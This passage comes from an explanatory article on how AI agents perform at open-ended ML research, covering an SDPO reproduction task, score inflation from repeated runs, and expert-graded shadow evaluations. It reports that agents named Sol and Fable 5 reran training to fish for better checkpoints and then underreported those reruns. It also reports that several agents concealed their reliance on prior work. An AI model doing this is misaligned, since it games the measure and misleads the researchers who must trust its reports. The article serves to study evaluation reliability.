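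| Fable 5.1 | Probably memorized | Below SDPO's score |
| Fable 5 | Had the paper's text | Below SDPO's score |

Astra rebuilt part of SDPO without mentioning the method, though it had searched the starting code for SDPO by name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results. It then presented a different change as its main new idea, though that change contributed little to its score.

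Knowing the method was therefore not enough to reproduce its results. The Fable 5 run with the paper is the clearest evidence, because the model could read the method instead of relying on memory. Astra's high score suggests that knowing the method helped, but Astra is also newer than Sol, so the difference between their scores does not measure the value of the paper alone.

In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, SDPO's performance depended on which weights the teacher used. The simplest version, in which the teacher always uses the model's latest weights, reached only 36.1%, worse than GRPO, and its training eventually became unstable. A teacher that kept its starting weights reached 48.8%, and one whose weights slowly followed the model's reached 49.3%. An agent that remembered the main idea but forgot this detail could easily conclude that SDPO does not work.

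Other reasonable choices also hurt results. When the teacher's instructions included the model's original answer, the teacher tended to repeat it, and final accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%. Testing the method on a small model to save compute could also mislead an agent, because SDPO did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A follow-up paper, *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026), uses SDPO only for wrong answers and GRPO for right ones, and notes that the quality of SDPO's guidance depends on the teacher.

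Details like these may explain why Fable 5.1's trials failed. They explain Fable 5's results less well, since the paper describes how to stabilize the teacher. The pattern resembles results on the older speedrun benchmark, where agents recovered less than half of a human speedup even when given pseudocode for the trick.

A published score can also be hard for anyone to reproduce, because it may depend on the original researchers' tuning. Garikaparthi and colleagues checked for this in ResearchGym, which also withholds a published method from the agent, by putting each method back into its task and confirming that it came close to its published score. Without such a check, an evaluator can't be sure that the whole shortfall is due to the agent.

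### How repeated runs inflate a score

Sol and Fable 5 both reported results that overstated how well their methods worked. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its final account mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of the measures, while Sol's did not mention them.

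Suppose a method has no effect, and the scores of repeated runs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected score of the best of *n* runs is

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + c_n \sigma$$

where *c*ₙ grows with the number of runs. For two runs it is 1/√π, or about 0.56. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' experiments with SDPO, scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between runs. That estimate comes from only three runs, but it is good enough for a rough calculation.

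| Number of runs | *c*ₙ | Expected false gain (points) | Share of a 7.6-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.6 | 21% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 | 28% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.6 | 34% |

With this much noise, an agent could appear to achieve a third of SDPO's gain by running the baseline 20 times and reporting the best run as a new method. Choosing the best checkpoint within each run would inflate the score further. An agent that repeats only its own method therefore gives itself an advantage over the baseline. Hübotter and colleagues also report the best checkpoint in some comparisons, but they do so for both SDPO and GRPO, so much of the bias should cancel out.

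Choosing the method first, then rerunning it with new random seeds and reporting the average, would fix this. Eight new runs would reduce the standard error to 1.4/√8, or about 0.5 points. That would reveal most of the false gain from 20 reruns, but a real gain of 1.1 points would still be hard to distinguish from noise, especially since the baseline's score is uncertain too.

Repeating runs more often is practical only when each run takes little compute. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes agents competing to train a small image classifier quickly, with each solution scored over 200 runs. At 24 GPU-hours per run, 200 runs of a post-training method would take 4,800 GPU-hours, more than the whole InnovationEval budget.

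Owen and Bye call the reruns likely reward hacking but leave open whether the agents meant to cheat or were confused. Both agents also exaggerated their originality. They described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work, even though their reasoning showed they had relied on it. Someone who uses such an agent for research would have to check every result, so the agent would save them less time.

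### Shadow evaluations on two unpublished papers

Evaluators can also prevent a model from knowing the answer by using unpublished research. Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on a paper's central question without seeing the paper and writes up its findings. The paper's authors then grade the result as they would any conference submission.

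One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data has changed in character. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees, additional money for GPUs and full web access.

The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented GPU servers that kept crashing and produced complete papers. People had to fix one fault in the agent software, and they also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

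The research was much worse. The original researchers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1, both clear rejections. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the tables question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

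The agents also made little use of good criticism. They could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds and found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

This fits the InnovationEval runs in which models already knew SDPO. In both studies, agents started with a promising idea but abandoned it or failed to develop it. When an early experiment failed, they often decided too quickly that the idea, rather than the experiment, was at fault.

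The two studies had different findings about agents' honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents began with attractive claims but withdrew those that experiments did not support. The difference may be because agents in InnovationEval had a number to raise, while those in the shadow evaluations had to write a paper that would convince an expert. This is only a guess, since the studies also used different models.

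Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether their first choice of software had held the agent back. Sol improved on Opus 4.8 by using real data, where Opus had mostly used artificial changes. But Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and still made no novel contribution.

There are good reasons to doubt that these rejections generalize. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They had also worked for months and used far more GPU time. No people attempted the same questions in six days, so the grades do not show how agents compare with researchers on an equal budget. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the study's leaders, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position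 in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study's design and interpretation. However, the agents left much of their money unspent and made basic mistakes in choosing data, so the papers would probably still have been rejected if the only change had been a larger budget.

### How few tasks the evidence rests on

InnovationEval has one task so far, and the shadow evaluations have two. An agent that could succeed at 30% of such tasks would still fail all three about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). At the usual 5% significance level, three failures rule out only success rates above about 63%. This calculation assumes that one agent attempted a random sample of tasks, which was not the case, so the real uncertainty is larger.

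Garikaparthi and colleagues' results show why a few failures can mislead. They ran a GPT-5 agent three times on each of five tasks, and it beat the supplied baselines in only one of the 15 runs. In that run, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, it also beat the method in the published paper, which conference reviewers had selected as one of the year's notable papers. A study with only one or two of the other tasks would have found no successes.

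More tasks would help, but for each one Kirgis and colleagues needed experts who had already answered the question and were willing to spend days grading. The personas paper is now public, so future models may learn its findings.
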